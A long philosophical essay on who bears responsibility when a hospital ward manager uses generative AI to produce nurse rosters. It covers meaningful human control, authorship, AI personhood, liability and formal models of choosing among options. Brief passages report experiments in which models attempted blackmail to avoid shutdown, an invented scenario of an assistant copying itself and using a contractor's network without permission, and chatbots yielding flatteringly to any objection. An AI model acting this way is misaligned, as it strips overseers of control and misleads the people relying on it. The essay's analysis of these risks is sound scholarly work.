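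Much of this dispute does not apply to the manager. Nobody could predict which rosters the model would generate, but the twelve acceptable ones were on her screen until Friday. Reading a roster before posting it removes most of the unpredictability that worried Matthias. That unpredictability returns if she lets the system act without her. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) uses the term "proxy gap" for cases where a generative agent acts on a user's behalf with partial autonomy, which weakens the user's knowledge and control. An agent that approved shift swaps overnight in the manager's name would fit that description.

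In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects a technology and its makers by taking the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by collapsing in a crash. Danaher cites her claim that this happens to the users of automated driving systems, who typically have no say in how the systems are designed. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Kozlovski notes, the candidates for responsibility included the designers, the engineers, the legislators who allowed the car on public roads, Uber, and the test driver on board, who was the closest to the accident.

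The manager is the person closest to the roster. But if the hospital bought the program to save her time, gave her one afternoon to read twelve rosters, and then reprimanded her for the mistake in the third week, she would have a good case that she was being blamed for a failure she had little control over.

She is still responsible for what she could have found out with the time and tools she had. It would have taken her seconds to count each nurse's nights, so it is fair to blame her for not doing it. She would not be to blame if the hospital's records wrongly listed a trainee as qualified for night duty, because she had no reason to suspect it.

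The usual remedy is meaningful human control, an idea that began in the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. "Tracking" requires the system, including the people and procedures around the software, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Writing the manager's name on a form satisfies neither condition. Kozlovski explains that tracing also requires that she be trained for the role and that it be technically feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

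Kozlovski objects that tracking assumes the reasons favour one option. When two rosters are on a par, the reasons favour neither, and a program that reaches an answer by giving every reason a precise weight relies on precision the reasons don't have. His example is an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages, who might reasonably negotiate or punish. No calculation will reveal the best response to the mutiny, because there may not be one.

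Meaningful control is also difficult in practice. Ben Green has argued that people often can't oversee the systems they are supposed to check, so rules requiring human oversight give false assurance and make flawed systems look legitimate. On the ward, meaningful control requires the manager to spend four hours reading twelve rosters carefully, and a hospital that won't provide that time shouldn't tell its nurses that the manager reviewed the options.

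### Controlling a decision without framing it

Suppose the hospital does pay, and she reads everything. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that a person can have full control and still lack something. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Luke Walton is an independent researcher whose company builds AI systems for small businesses, and he discloses that AI models helped draft the paper.

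Walton describes a recruiter whose firm uses a system to rank applicants by how likely each is to become a "high performer". She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. But nobody at the firm decided what a good hire is, or whether the system's definition suited this job. The definition came from the product and the firm's old hiring data. Walton calls such a definition the evaluative frame of the decision. The recruiter has control because she can intervene in how the system operates, but the decision lacks authorship, which requires somebody to confront the value choice in the frame, recognise it as a choice, and make it.

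Unlike Elish's operators, who had too little control, the recruiter had plenty but exercised no judgement. Walton still expects her to be blamed, because she is the last person to handle the decision and the easiest to replace. He thinks the fault lies mainly with whoever bought and configured the system.

A defender of meaningful human control could reply that a system with a bad definition of merit isn't tracking the relevant moral reasons, so it already fails the theory's standard. Walton answers that a frame can be good even if nobody chose it. His example is support software that sorts requests by how likely they are to escalate. The software uses a definition everyone accepts, but its operator has never considered what would make a prediction good enough to act on.

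A person can be an author without working out their values from scratch. Walton counts it as authorship when a doctor uses AI to draft her notes, works to standards that her profession set and that she adopted when she joined it, and checks each note against what happened in the room before signing.

The manager is somewhere between the doctor and the recruiter. She wrote most of the requirements herself. But if she typed only that fairness "matters a lot", the model may have determined how much weight it got, and the twelve rosters would reflect that weight. She could read all twelve without asking whether an even split of night shifts is the right measure of fairness.

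The philosopher Jannik Zeiser requires only that the decision maker be able to endorse and explain the values in the system's recommendation, whereas Walton insists that somebody must actually have made the judgement. Two managers might post the same roster and later give the nurses the same good defence of it. One worked out the defence before posting the roster, while the other made it up on the spot. Only the first manager's reasons could have led her to post a different roster. That seems to be a real difference, and it favours Walton's view.

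This failure is also very hard to detect from outside, which limits how far anyone could use authorship to assign blame. Long before AI, plenty of offices inherited their standards without thinking about them. Walton accepts this but claims that fluent AI output makes the failure easier to fall into and harder to notice. That is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements. In any case, the manager can protect herself with little effort by writing down how she would trade off night shifts against requests before she opens the first roster.

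### Full blame, partial credit

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that the manager may deserve little praise if the roster works well, although she could deserve full blame if it goes wrong. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome just by being reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit for a good one, they must have put in effort, shown talent or made a sacrifice. Generative AI lets people produce good work without doing any of these.

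On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2023), Danaher, one of the paper's co-authors, quotes its published claim that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit". But the bar may have stayed where it was. Credit always required effort, talent or sacrifice. A good roster used to be evidence of these because nobody could make one without them, but it no longer is now that AI can generate one.

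The asymmetry is also less strange than it first sounds, because it applies most clearly to careless people. A manager who posts a roster without reading it gets no credit if it works and is blamed if it doesn't, just as a driver who looks at his phone gets no credit for getting home safely and is blamed if he crashes. A manager who checked everything she reasonably could isn't negligent, so the argument doesn't make her blameworthy when something unforeseeable goes wrong.

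The credit she deserves for selecting well depends on what her selection added. Suppose that only one of the twelve rosters puts an experienced nurse beside each new one on every night shift, and she chooses it because she notices this and knows why it matters. She deserves credit for choosing the roster, though not for constructing it. If she had chosen the same roster only because it was first on the list, she would deserve none. If the twelve were all equally good, even the best judge of rosters could not have added anything by selecting one. The credit due to a skilled chooser therefore depends on how much acceptable options differ and how reliably she can identify the better ones, both of which are empirical questions.

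The manager may also deserve credit for reasoning that doesn't show in the finished roster. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) distinguishes owning an output, such as getting credit for a solution, from owning the reasoning behind it, which requires actively constructing and evaluating it, not just reviewing what the AI produced. A manager who works out for herself how much an evening off is worth has done some of that reasoning, even though she never drew a roster grid.

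This may be little comfort to people whose jobs are turning into supervision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", in which work gets done well but human workers can claim fewer of the results as their own achievements. Surveys could test whether the public really assigns credit and blame this unevenly.

### Does somebody have to bear the weight?

Unlike the arguments so far, the one in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) would lose none of its force if the AI were always right. Susienka argues that someone who is sentenced to life in prison, or refused insurance cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision maker who understands what the decision means for their particular life and personally endorses it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people are entitled to simply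 as human moral agents. In her view, an AI system can't give this respect because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reports the system's output doesn't give it either, even if human experts would have passed the same sentence.

Susienka thinks that the people who decide lose something too, because when they stop making such judgements, they also stop asking whether the rules behind them are good. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she leaves the choice of cases to public debate.

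A common reply is that people have a right to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox objects that this assumes the people who build the machine know what "better" is. If they are unsure, fixing an objective in advance can stop the machine from taking their uncertainty into account. Cox's objection weakens the reply but does not prove Susienka right. Her argument depends on the intuition that a correct verdict can still wrong the person who receives it. A defendant who would prefer a shorter sentence to a thoughtful judge may not share that intuition.

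Danaher comes closest to the opposite view. He discusses tragic choices, where two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and any decision leaves a moral stain. Doctors who had to allocate ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic faced such choices. People cope by pretending that the choice isn't tragic, by making it and suffering for it, or by handing it to somebody else, who suffers instead. Because machines don't suffer, Danaher argues that delegating some tragic choices to them would spare people this burden, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible for the outcome. He thinks we should welcome the responsibility gap in these cases.

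He adds that the choice must really be tragic, and that the system must be reliable and engage with the moral trade-offs. He also says people must keep enough hard choices for themselves that their moral abilities don't weaken. He admits that some will call an ordinary choice tragic to escape blame for it.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. In Danaher's version of the objection, a hospital's management team would be responsible if it divided a budget between treatments itself, so it is hard to see why letting a machine do it should change that. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless, as it often is when two sides go to an arbitrator. He adds that arguably no one should have been blamed for a truly tragic choice in the first place.

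That second reply seems right, but it supports less than Danaher wants. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, then neither does the doctor who makes it in person, and we could spare her blame without a machine. A machine would still spare her the distress of deciding, but Susienka would answer that the patient has a claim to some of that distress.

Someone who isn't to blame for a choice still has a duty to explain it. A hospital could accept that nobody is to blame for who got the last ventilator and still send someone to tell the other patient's family what rule it used and why. Susienka would probably want more than this, since the person sent might only be reporting a result.

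Most of the manager's decisions aren't tragic, because she can make up for an unfair month in the next one. But if two nurses each ask for the same night off to sit with a dying parent, and the ward can spare only one, the manager can't make it up to the other later. She could draw lots or let the program decide, and perhaps nobody should blame her for that. The manager should still be the one to tell the nurse who has to work that night.

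## Whether an AI system can bear responsibility

The hospital could also let the program choose one of the twelve rosters and post it. People who object to this kind of delegation often quote a line, attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual, that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision.

Nobody can now check the original page, because a flood destroyed it in 2019. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the photograph of the page to a tweet of February 2017. The person who posted it said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979, and Willison's informant says that somebody found it while going through their father's work documents. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, although branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. IBM's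 website now cites the line as "IBM Training Manual, 1979" at the head of Doug Bonderud's (2025) article *AI decision-making*. The date therefore depends on one person's account of a lost page, and the word "manual" may be a later addition, but these doubts don't weaken the argument itself.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument needs a step that the page doesn't state:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
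2. Only something that can be held accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

Step 2 is too strong. When two nurses want the same night off and the manager draws lots, the draw determines who works, and nobody can hold a slip of paper accountable. People accept this because the manager decided to draw lots and they can ask her why. They seem to want somebody to be accountable for every decision, but not necessarily whoever or whatever made it. On this weaker premise, the program may post the roster as long as the hospital has named a person who will answer for it and can overrule it.

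One argument for the stronger premise is practical. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". If the director, the software company and the manager each answer for part of the roster, the nurses may be sent from one to the next. But the hospital can avoid this by naming one person to answer for the whole roster, and that person doesn't have to be the one who chooses it.

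Step 2 may also hold for some decisions and not others. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson says that the right kind of AI for a task depends partly on how essential human responsibility is to that task. A judge has to ground a ruling in law, so she needs a system that retrieves documented cases rather than one that may invent them.

IBM's head of AI ethics, Francesca Rossi, still agrees with step 1. She said in an interview with IBM that "the only accountable entity is the human being" and that AI will never be accountable for what someone generates with it. Whether "never" is right depends on what being held accountable involves.

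### Blame, reasons and payment

Suppose the program posts the roster that gives the newest nurses most of the night shifts, and a tired nurse gives a patient the wrong dose. Someone might ask whether the program deserves blame, whether it can give reasons for the roster, or whether a court could make it pay damages, and these questions can have different answers.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for damage it caused. The law allows this because the ship's owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Nobody thinks the ship deserves to be sold or asks it for an explanation. By contrast, a six-year-old who hits his brother can usually explain why, but adults don't blame him as they would another adult, and no court would fine him.

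Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders separated accountability from responsibility in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They held, roughly, that a program can be the source of a moral harm, and so the right thing to correct or delete, without being responsible for it. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes their claim that there is room for a concept of moral agent "not necessarily exhibiting free will or mental states". This is a weaker kind of accountability than being open to blame or owing a repair. A hospital is sensible to delete a faulty rostering program, but it would also remove a faulty infusion pump without holding the pump to account.

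### The comparison with companies

The most developed case for going further starts from companies, which people often blame and sue even though they have no brain or body. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company "infected with the disease of sloppiness", yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks the law should have treated the company itself as responsible, because the fault lay more in its procedures than in any one employee. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List uses the same reasoning to support civil and even criminal liability for companies.

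List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The entity must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have the information it needs to judge its options, and control which option it takes. A well-run company can meet all three. It has a compliance department, perhaps an ethics committee, and it can change a policy after somebody shows it to be unfair. None of the conditions requires a biological body, so List concludes that an AI system could meet them in principle. He also suggests that companies are already artificial intelligences, made up of people rather than computer chips.

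He holds that an AI system must itself qualify as responsible, and that it doesn't become responsible just because nobody else is. A hurricane, for example, isn't responsible for the damage it does, even when no human is to blame.

One objection is that people design, own and operate AI systems, so any responsibility must trace back to them. List answers that parents shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The analogy would suit a system that had left its makers' control. It suits a commercial rostering program less well because, unlike the parents of an adult, the company that sells the program can alter it every week and earns money from it.

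A more serious difficulty is that companies are made of people who are already responsible. When the nurses complain to the hospital, a person reads the letter, feels embarrassed, and rewrites the policy. List admits that people make up a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist. He also considers the worry that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do, and replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds. That reply may show that companies can be responsible, but it doesn't show that something with no people in it could respond in the same way.

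Some philosophers also reject the premise that a group can be an agent in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports the view that a group's agency is only an aggregate of its members' agency. If that is correct, blaming the ferry company is shorthand for blaming the people in it, and the comparison doesn't support the claim that an AI system can bear responsibility.

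### Responding to moral reasons

Of List's conditions for responsibility, AI systems have the most trouble meeting moral agency. He wrote in 2021 that the first generation of systems came nowhere near it. In a 2025 paper, he argues that an AI system could have free will, which he defines as having goals, having real alternatives, and controlling its actions through its own beliefs and aims. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because a simple description of its rules explains its moves just as well as beliefs and aims would. But List says that free will isn't sufficient for responsibility. Great apes plausibly have it but lack the moral thinking that responsibility requires.

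Chatbots' fluency makes this harder to judge. If the manager asks a model why the newest nurses got the night shifts, it will produce a reason. If she objects that new nurses make more mistakes when tired, it will probably generate an apology and another roster. This looks like what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls being "conversable", which means that people can challenge an agent with moral reasons and get justifications in return.

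The model might be giving way only because it is agreeable. Rossi complained in her IBM interview that chatbots keep telling users what great ideas they have. The manager could test this with a bad objection, such as that nurses whose surnames begin with A should never work weekends. If the model gives way just as readily, it isn't responding to reasons, or at least not to good ones.

The reason it gives may also, as mentioned earlier, have played no part in producing the roster. List says that a mental state causes an action when two things are true: without the state the agent would not have acted that way, and with it the agent would have acted the same way in other similar circumstances. The manager can run a crude version of this test on instructions. She deletes every mention of fairness from her request and generates the rosters again, several times. If the nights fall on the newest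 nurses just as often, the instruction to be fair wasn't doing anything, whatever the model said about it. (If the pattern changes, she has learned that the instruction mattered, which is still some way from showing that the model cares about fairness.)

Researchers disagree about whether language models have stable beliefs. List notes that a model may answer different users inconsistently, which suggests that it does not. He also cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who argue that an accurate internal picture of the world could help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical matter. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that models represent places and dates internally in ways that survive changes of wording, but they did not test whether a moral reason governs what a model does from one case to the next.

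List describes two ways developers can try to build the capacity for moral judgement into an AI system. They can write moral rules into it, which makes compliance easier to verify but requires somebody to codify morality first. Or they can train it on examples of good decisions, which may come closer to human judgement but is harder to check in advance. A trained system may also learn a narrower lesson than its trainers intended. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to a puppy that has learned not to urinate in the living room but thinks the bedroom is allowed. Similarly, a model corrected for overloading new nurses might start overloading temporary staff.

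Michael Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, thinks requiring moral AI would be too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality. He is surely right about rosters, since a hospital can count each nurse's night shifts without settling whether the program is a moral agent. But a nurse who thinks the roster is unjust wants someone to answer her objection. The count can't do that, and neither can the "ethical black box" that List borrows from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. This device logs a system's internal data, like a flight recorder, and investigators could use the log to reconstruct how the roster came about.

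### Understanding what is at stake

Susienka thinks a decision maker has to be self-conscious and share human vulnerability. Rossi takes a similar view. When her cat needed two serious operations, a chatbot gave her sharp questions for the surgeon and asked her to report back. "But of course it doesn't care about my cat," she told IBM. She thinks questions of value depend on having a body and living among other people, so it is a mistake to ask an AI to settle them.

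List requires much less. He thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, and to meet his knowledge condition for responsibility, an agent needs only access to the relevant information. A language model can already describe in detail what happens to a patient who gets ten times the prescribed dose, so if understanding means only that, current systems have a fair amount of it.

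Leibo and colleagues go further and call consciousness irrelevant to accountability. They imagine a man who trains an AI on his own diaries and messages and names it executor of his will. How well it does the job depends on whether it is faithful to his wishes, consistent, competent and hard to manipulate. They also complain that people apply a double standard, debating an AI's rights because it might be conscious but demanding impossible proof of consciousness before giving it any responsibilities.

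The double standard may be justified, because wrongly protecting a machine wastes some effort, while wrongly blaming one can let a negligent person off. The executor example shows that an AI could be good at a job, which isn't the same as being to blame when the job goes badly. An heir who was cheated out of a house might be satisfied with getting it back, whatever the executor feels. But if she also wants the executor to understand what it did to her, what it feels matters a great deal, and there is no agreed test for whether it can understand.

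Companies don't feel anything either. Someone who thinks blame requires felt understanding must hold either that a company has this understanding through its staff, or that companies never really deserve blame and people only talk as if they did. Both positions are defensible, and under either one, the comparison with companies gives no reason to blame an AI.

### Which system was it?

Blame and punishment have to fall on whoever acted, and with AI systems it can be hard to identify who that was. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her network has been using a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist,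 and nobody recognises the build number of the agent that authorised the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, and the answer isn't obvious.

"Thin" identification ties each AI action to a human, while "thick" identification picks out an AI agent with stable goals of its own. A court needs thin identification to find the person who sent the agent. To deter the agent itself, the court needs thick identification, because penalizing the wrong system would not deter that agent.

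The story is invented, but according to the paper, even today a "single" agent is often several instances built on more than one model. A hospital could easily have the same problem. One model proposes the rosters, another checks them, a third posts the chosen one, and all three sessions close. By the time the nurse makes her mistake in the third week, the supplier may have replaced the first model with a newer version. Reprimanding the new version would be like reprimanding a manager for a roster made by her predecessor.

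Companies have solved this problem reasonably well. A hospital trust can replace every employee and still owe its debts, because its name, registration and accounts continue. Owners sometimes escape a company's debts by closing it and starting another, known as a phoenix company. Leibo and colleagues point out that an AI agent could do the same by cloning itself and acquiring new credentials, at almost no cost. They suggest countering this by making identities non-transferable, keeping permanent records of which agent created which, and having model providers refuse service to sanctioned agents. These measures might be enough for a court to identify which account to debit. It is a separate question whether the registered agent is still the one that did the harm, in any sense that would make blame fair, although the same could be asked of an old company with entirely new staff.

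### Something to lose, and a way to make amends

Sparrow thought nobody could hold an autonomous weapon responsible because nobody could punish it. Arbel and colleagues disagree, at least about deterrence. They think a penalty can deter an AI system without hurting it. If the system pursues a goal, and a court can take away the money or computing power it needs for that goal, a competent system has a reason to behave. They compare a legal system that can reach only the humans behind an AI to one that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's killing spree but not the employee. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the killings just by not committing them.

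For now, a rostering model has no money or licence to lose. Its developer can retrain it, and Leibo and colleagues count retraining among the things a sanction can achieve, along with deterring others, satisfying people's wish for retribution and taking a faulty system out of use. Retraining and removal work even on a system that doesn't care what happens to it, so they are as much maintenance as punishment. Deterrence needs a system that looks ahead and protects its goals. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This suggests that some systems will act to protect their goals, but it is far from showing that they would weigh a possible fine next year against a convenient shortcut today. A system that tried to avoid the fine would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

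Nobody can imprison a company, but a fine reduces what its shareholders receive and can lead to its directors losing their jobs. Shareholders and directors consider these risks in advance.

Making amends is easier to arrange. List would license AI for high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives were fit to be held responsible, and he suggests backing this with assets, guarantees or insurance. Under Roman law, an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable only up to its value. On this model, Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance for AI agents.

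A program can already produce a corrected roster within seconds, and if it keeps records, it can give a nurse back the two evenings she lost when it schedules the next month. It can't pay the injured patient without access to money, which a legislature could provide through a bank account and an insurance policy. Having both wouldn't bring the system any closer to deserving blame, because neither requires a mind.

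### Personhood as a practical device

Some recent proposals for AI personhood do not depend on what AI systems are really like. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it is conscious. The law treats a ship as a defendant because that helps creditors. Similarly, a state could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote.

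They worry most about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They conclude that the simpler rule of requiring every AI to have a named human owner or guardian won't be enough, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies, and those who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. They propose instead to register the agent itself, so that a court can seize its capital or revoke its right to operate.

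Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would solve thin identification because the certificate could be traced to a human owner. They rely on competition for thick identification. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share the certificate only with AIs that have the same goals, because A-corps that shared it carelessly would be robbed or sued until they ran out of money. The survivors would behave like single agents and respond to the threat of damages.

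That is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it describes the long run. Until then, the A-corps that fail will leave victims without compensation, and some badly run ones might make a lot of money before anyone sues them.

Even if an AI has no owner, someone may still be able to pay for harm it causes. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses Orphan AI, a system made by a company called Parent. The law could hold Parent strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, even if Parent couldn't have foreseen or prevented what Orphan did. The proposal by Leibo and colleagues makes most sense in the harder case they raise, where contributors all over the world build the agent from open-source code.

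### The liability shield

Critics fear that AI personhood would mainly benefit the companies that use AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that personhood could protect manufacturers and users from liability, weaken their incentive to make systems safe, and leave injured people suing an AI with no assets. The paper quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, who thought it would be hard to justify treating people as "essentially immune" because they used a robot.

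To illustrate the effect on incentives with invented figures, suppose the rostering program has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $400,000 injury, and a $20,000 safety check would remove the risk. A hospital that must pay for the whole injury expects to lose $40,000, so it buys the check. If the program is instead a legal person with a $50,000 fund, and the patient can claim only against that fund, the hospital expects to lose $5,000 and skips the check. If the injury then happens, the patient is left with $350,000 in uncompensated costs.

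Compulsory insurance for the full amount would pay the patient. It would also restore the incentive if the insurer could tell a checked program from an unchecked one and charged accordingly. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* accepts that such safeguards are possible but says they would require substantially restructuring existing law.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues against AI personhood, which it calls an "opaque" legal fiction, and proposes a "permeable" one that traces liability back to the people whose choices the system carries out. List is sympathetic to AI responsibility, but he also wants to stop anyone escaping liability because "the algorithm did it". Where a system isn't fit to be responsible, he would require its legal representatives to take full responsibility, or make its owners or operators strictly liable. Da Silva replies that such transfers can only work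 by applying independently justified rules about group responsibility, so AI would need no special rule.

A court doesn't need to find that an AI system is a moral agent to hold someone liable for what it does. In a footnote, List reports a referee's comment that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard. A program that can't reason morally might still act unreasonably by that standard, and whoever deployed it could be liable, much as an employer is for an employee.

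It is also unclear who would bear a sanction on the program. If the hospital tops up the program's fund after each judgment, the hospital is paying the fine. If it instead deletes the program and installs a fresh copy, nobody pays once the fund is empty. When an agent really has no owner, a court may only be able to seize its money and cut off its servers. In the ward's case, a court can already find the hospital and the software company, so making the rostering program a legal person would mostly limit what they owe.

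## What formal models say about generating and screening

The ward gains very little from the four hours the manager spends reading twelve rosters if the rosters hardly differ or if she can't tell the better ones from the worse. A simple model of selection quantifies both conditions.

The model assumes that every option has a true quality, expressed as a single number, and that these qualities follow a normal distribution, the bell curve on which most options lie near the average and very good or very bad ones are rare. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how widely the options spread, and about two-thirds of them lie within one σ of the average. The author calculated the figures in σ below from these assumptions, not from measurements of real rosters.

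### What more options are worth

A manager who judged rosters without error and picked the better of two random ones could expect a roster 0.56σ above the average. With ten rosters she could expect 1.54σ, and with a hundred, 2.51σ. The expected gain from picking the best of n rosters, in units of σ, is written m(n).

Evaluators make mistakes. Evaluator accuracy, written ρ, is the correlation between an evaluator's scores and the true quality of the options, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. An evaluator who compares two random options will prefer the better one about 70 per cent of the time if their accuracy is 0.6, and about 60 per cent of the time if it is 0.3.

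The average gain from selecting then follows in three steps.

1. The manager scores n rosters and takes the one with the highest score. That score lies, on average, m(n) standard deviations above her average score.
2. Her scores track quality only partly. A roster that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only ρ·σ better than the average roster.
3. Her expected gain is therefore ρ·σ·m(n).

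| Options | Gain at accuracy 0.3 | Gain at accuracy 0.6 | Gain at accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17σ | 0.34σ | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 0.46σ | 0.92σ | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 0.56σ | 1.12σ | 1.87σ |
| 100 | 0.75σ | 1.50σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 0.97σ | 1.94σ | 3.24σ |

A manager with an accuracy of 0.6 gains more from choosing among ten rosters than a manager with an accuracy of 0.3 gains from choosing among a hundred. The second manager would have to score about 570 rosters to match the first manager's gain. Doubling accuracy doubles the gain for any number of options, while each extra batch of options adds less than the one before.

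### What picking costs

Twelve of the manager's twenty rosters passed her rules. Suppose the rules set a minimum standard of quality that six in ten rosters meet. A random acceptable roster then averages 0.64σ above the mean of all twenty, because the rules have removed the worst ones. The best of the twenty averages 1.87σ above that mean. So a manager who picks at random from the acceptable rosters gets one that is, on average, a little over 1.2σ worse than the best.

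She isn't a perfect chooser, though, and the rules have made her task harder. The twelve rosters that passed differ less in quality than the original twenty, with a spread of only about 0.65σ, and an evaluator whose accuracy is 0.6 over all rosters has an accuracy of only about 0.44 among the acceptable ones. Careful reading would still get her a roster of about 1.2σ on average, roughly half a σ better than picking one of the twelve arbitrarily.

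That calculation overstates how much the rules help. If they check only things like headcount, which are unrelated to how well a roster treats people, a random acceptable roster is no better than average and the best of the twelve is 1.63σ above it. Picking at random then sacrifices more quality. It sacrifices none when σ is zero, as with identical soup cans.

### Similar options and flattering scores

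Twenty rosters from one model are unlikely to be twenty independent draws. The model may tend to give night shifts to new nurses, for example, which would make all twenty somewhat worse. If r is the correlation between the qualities of any two options, a share r of the variation is common to them all, and selecting among them can't change that share. The gain from selection is then √(1−r) times what it would be with independent options, provided that accuracy is measured among the options in the set. At r = 0.5 the manager keeps about 71 per cent of the gain, and at r = 0.75 half.

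The winning roster's score also overstates its quality, even if her scores are right on average. A roster usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because she overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three alternatives that are all worth zero. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it can expect to be disappointed by that amount.

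If she scores ten rosters in units of quality with an accuracy of 0.6, the top score averages 2.56σ above the mean, while the roster with that score averages only 0.92σ above it. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate back towards the value expected before scoring. In this model, this means multiplying the score's distance from the mean by ρ², here 0.36.

In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced some simulated figures that a faulty program had produced. The corrected figures still show that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives lie further apart. A clearly superior roster gets the top score because it is better. The manager's scores are most misleading when the rosters are nearly equal, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

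The correction does not change the ranking if she judged every roster with the same care. If she skimmed some, it pulls their scores back further, so a skimmed roster that looked wonderful may drop below a carefully read one that looked good.

The bell curve leaves out a worse version of the problem. Suppose one roster in five hundred has a fault that makes it score extremely well, such as listing nurses on leave as available. She probably won't see a faulty roster among ten, but a thousand will very likely include at least one, and it will probably get the highest score.

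### When to stop reading

The table leaves out the time it takes to read. Suppose the manager needs twenty minutes to read one roster properly, and she values that time as much as an improvement of 0.05σ. How many rosters should she read?

The economic theory of search, to which Martin Weitzman's 1979 paper "Optimal Search for the Best Alternative" is a standard reference, answers with a threshold. She should stop at the first roster whose quality reaches a value v, set so that the expected gain from one more look equals its cost c. With z = v/σ, the condition is

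σ·[φ(z) − z·(1 − Φ(z))] = c,

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of options below it. For c = 0.05σ, v is about 1.26σ. Roughly one roster in ten beats that, and those that do beat it by about 0.48σ on average, so another look gains about 0.05σ, exactly what it costs.

She will read about ten rosters on average. The roster she stops at averages 1.73σ, and subtracting 0.48σ for the reading leaves 1.26σ (figures are rounded). If she had instead decided to read ten and take the best, she would have been left with only 1.04σ, because she would have read all ten even when the third was excellent.

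The same rule describes the head nurse who draws up rosters by hand. If drawing one up takes effort worth 0.45σ and checking it takes 0.05σ, her threshold is −0.19σ, slightly below average, and she will usually finish after one or two. Simon's satisficer needs a standard, and here it follows from these two amounts of effort. The model also predicts, as Simon expected, that standards rise when good alternatives are plentiful, since effortless generation lifts the threshold from −0.19σ to 1.26σ. But the number of rosters checked rises only to about ten, even if an AI can produce a million, because the manager still has to read each one.

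When reading takes effort, a less accurate reader should read fewer rosters. The earlier comparison, in which a manager with an accuracy of 0.3 needed hundreds of rosters to catch up with her colleague, assumed that reading took no effort. If reading each roster takes effort equivalent to 0.05σ, the manager with an accuracy of 0.6 should stop after about six, for a net gain of 0.6σ, and the one with 0.3 after about four, for a net gain of 0.18σ. The less accurate manager learns less from each roster, so fewer are worth reading. Once the effort per roster exceeds about 0.4·ρ·σ, a manager does best to post any acceptable roster without reading any.

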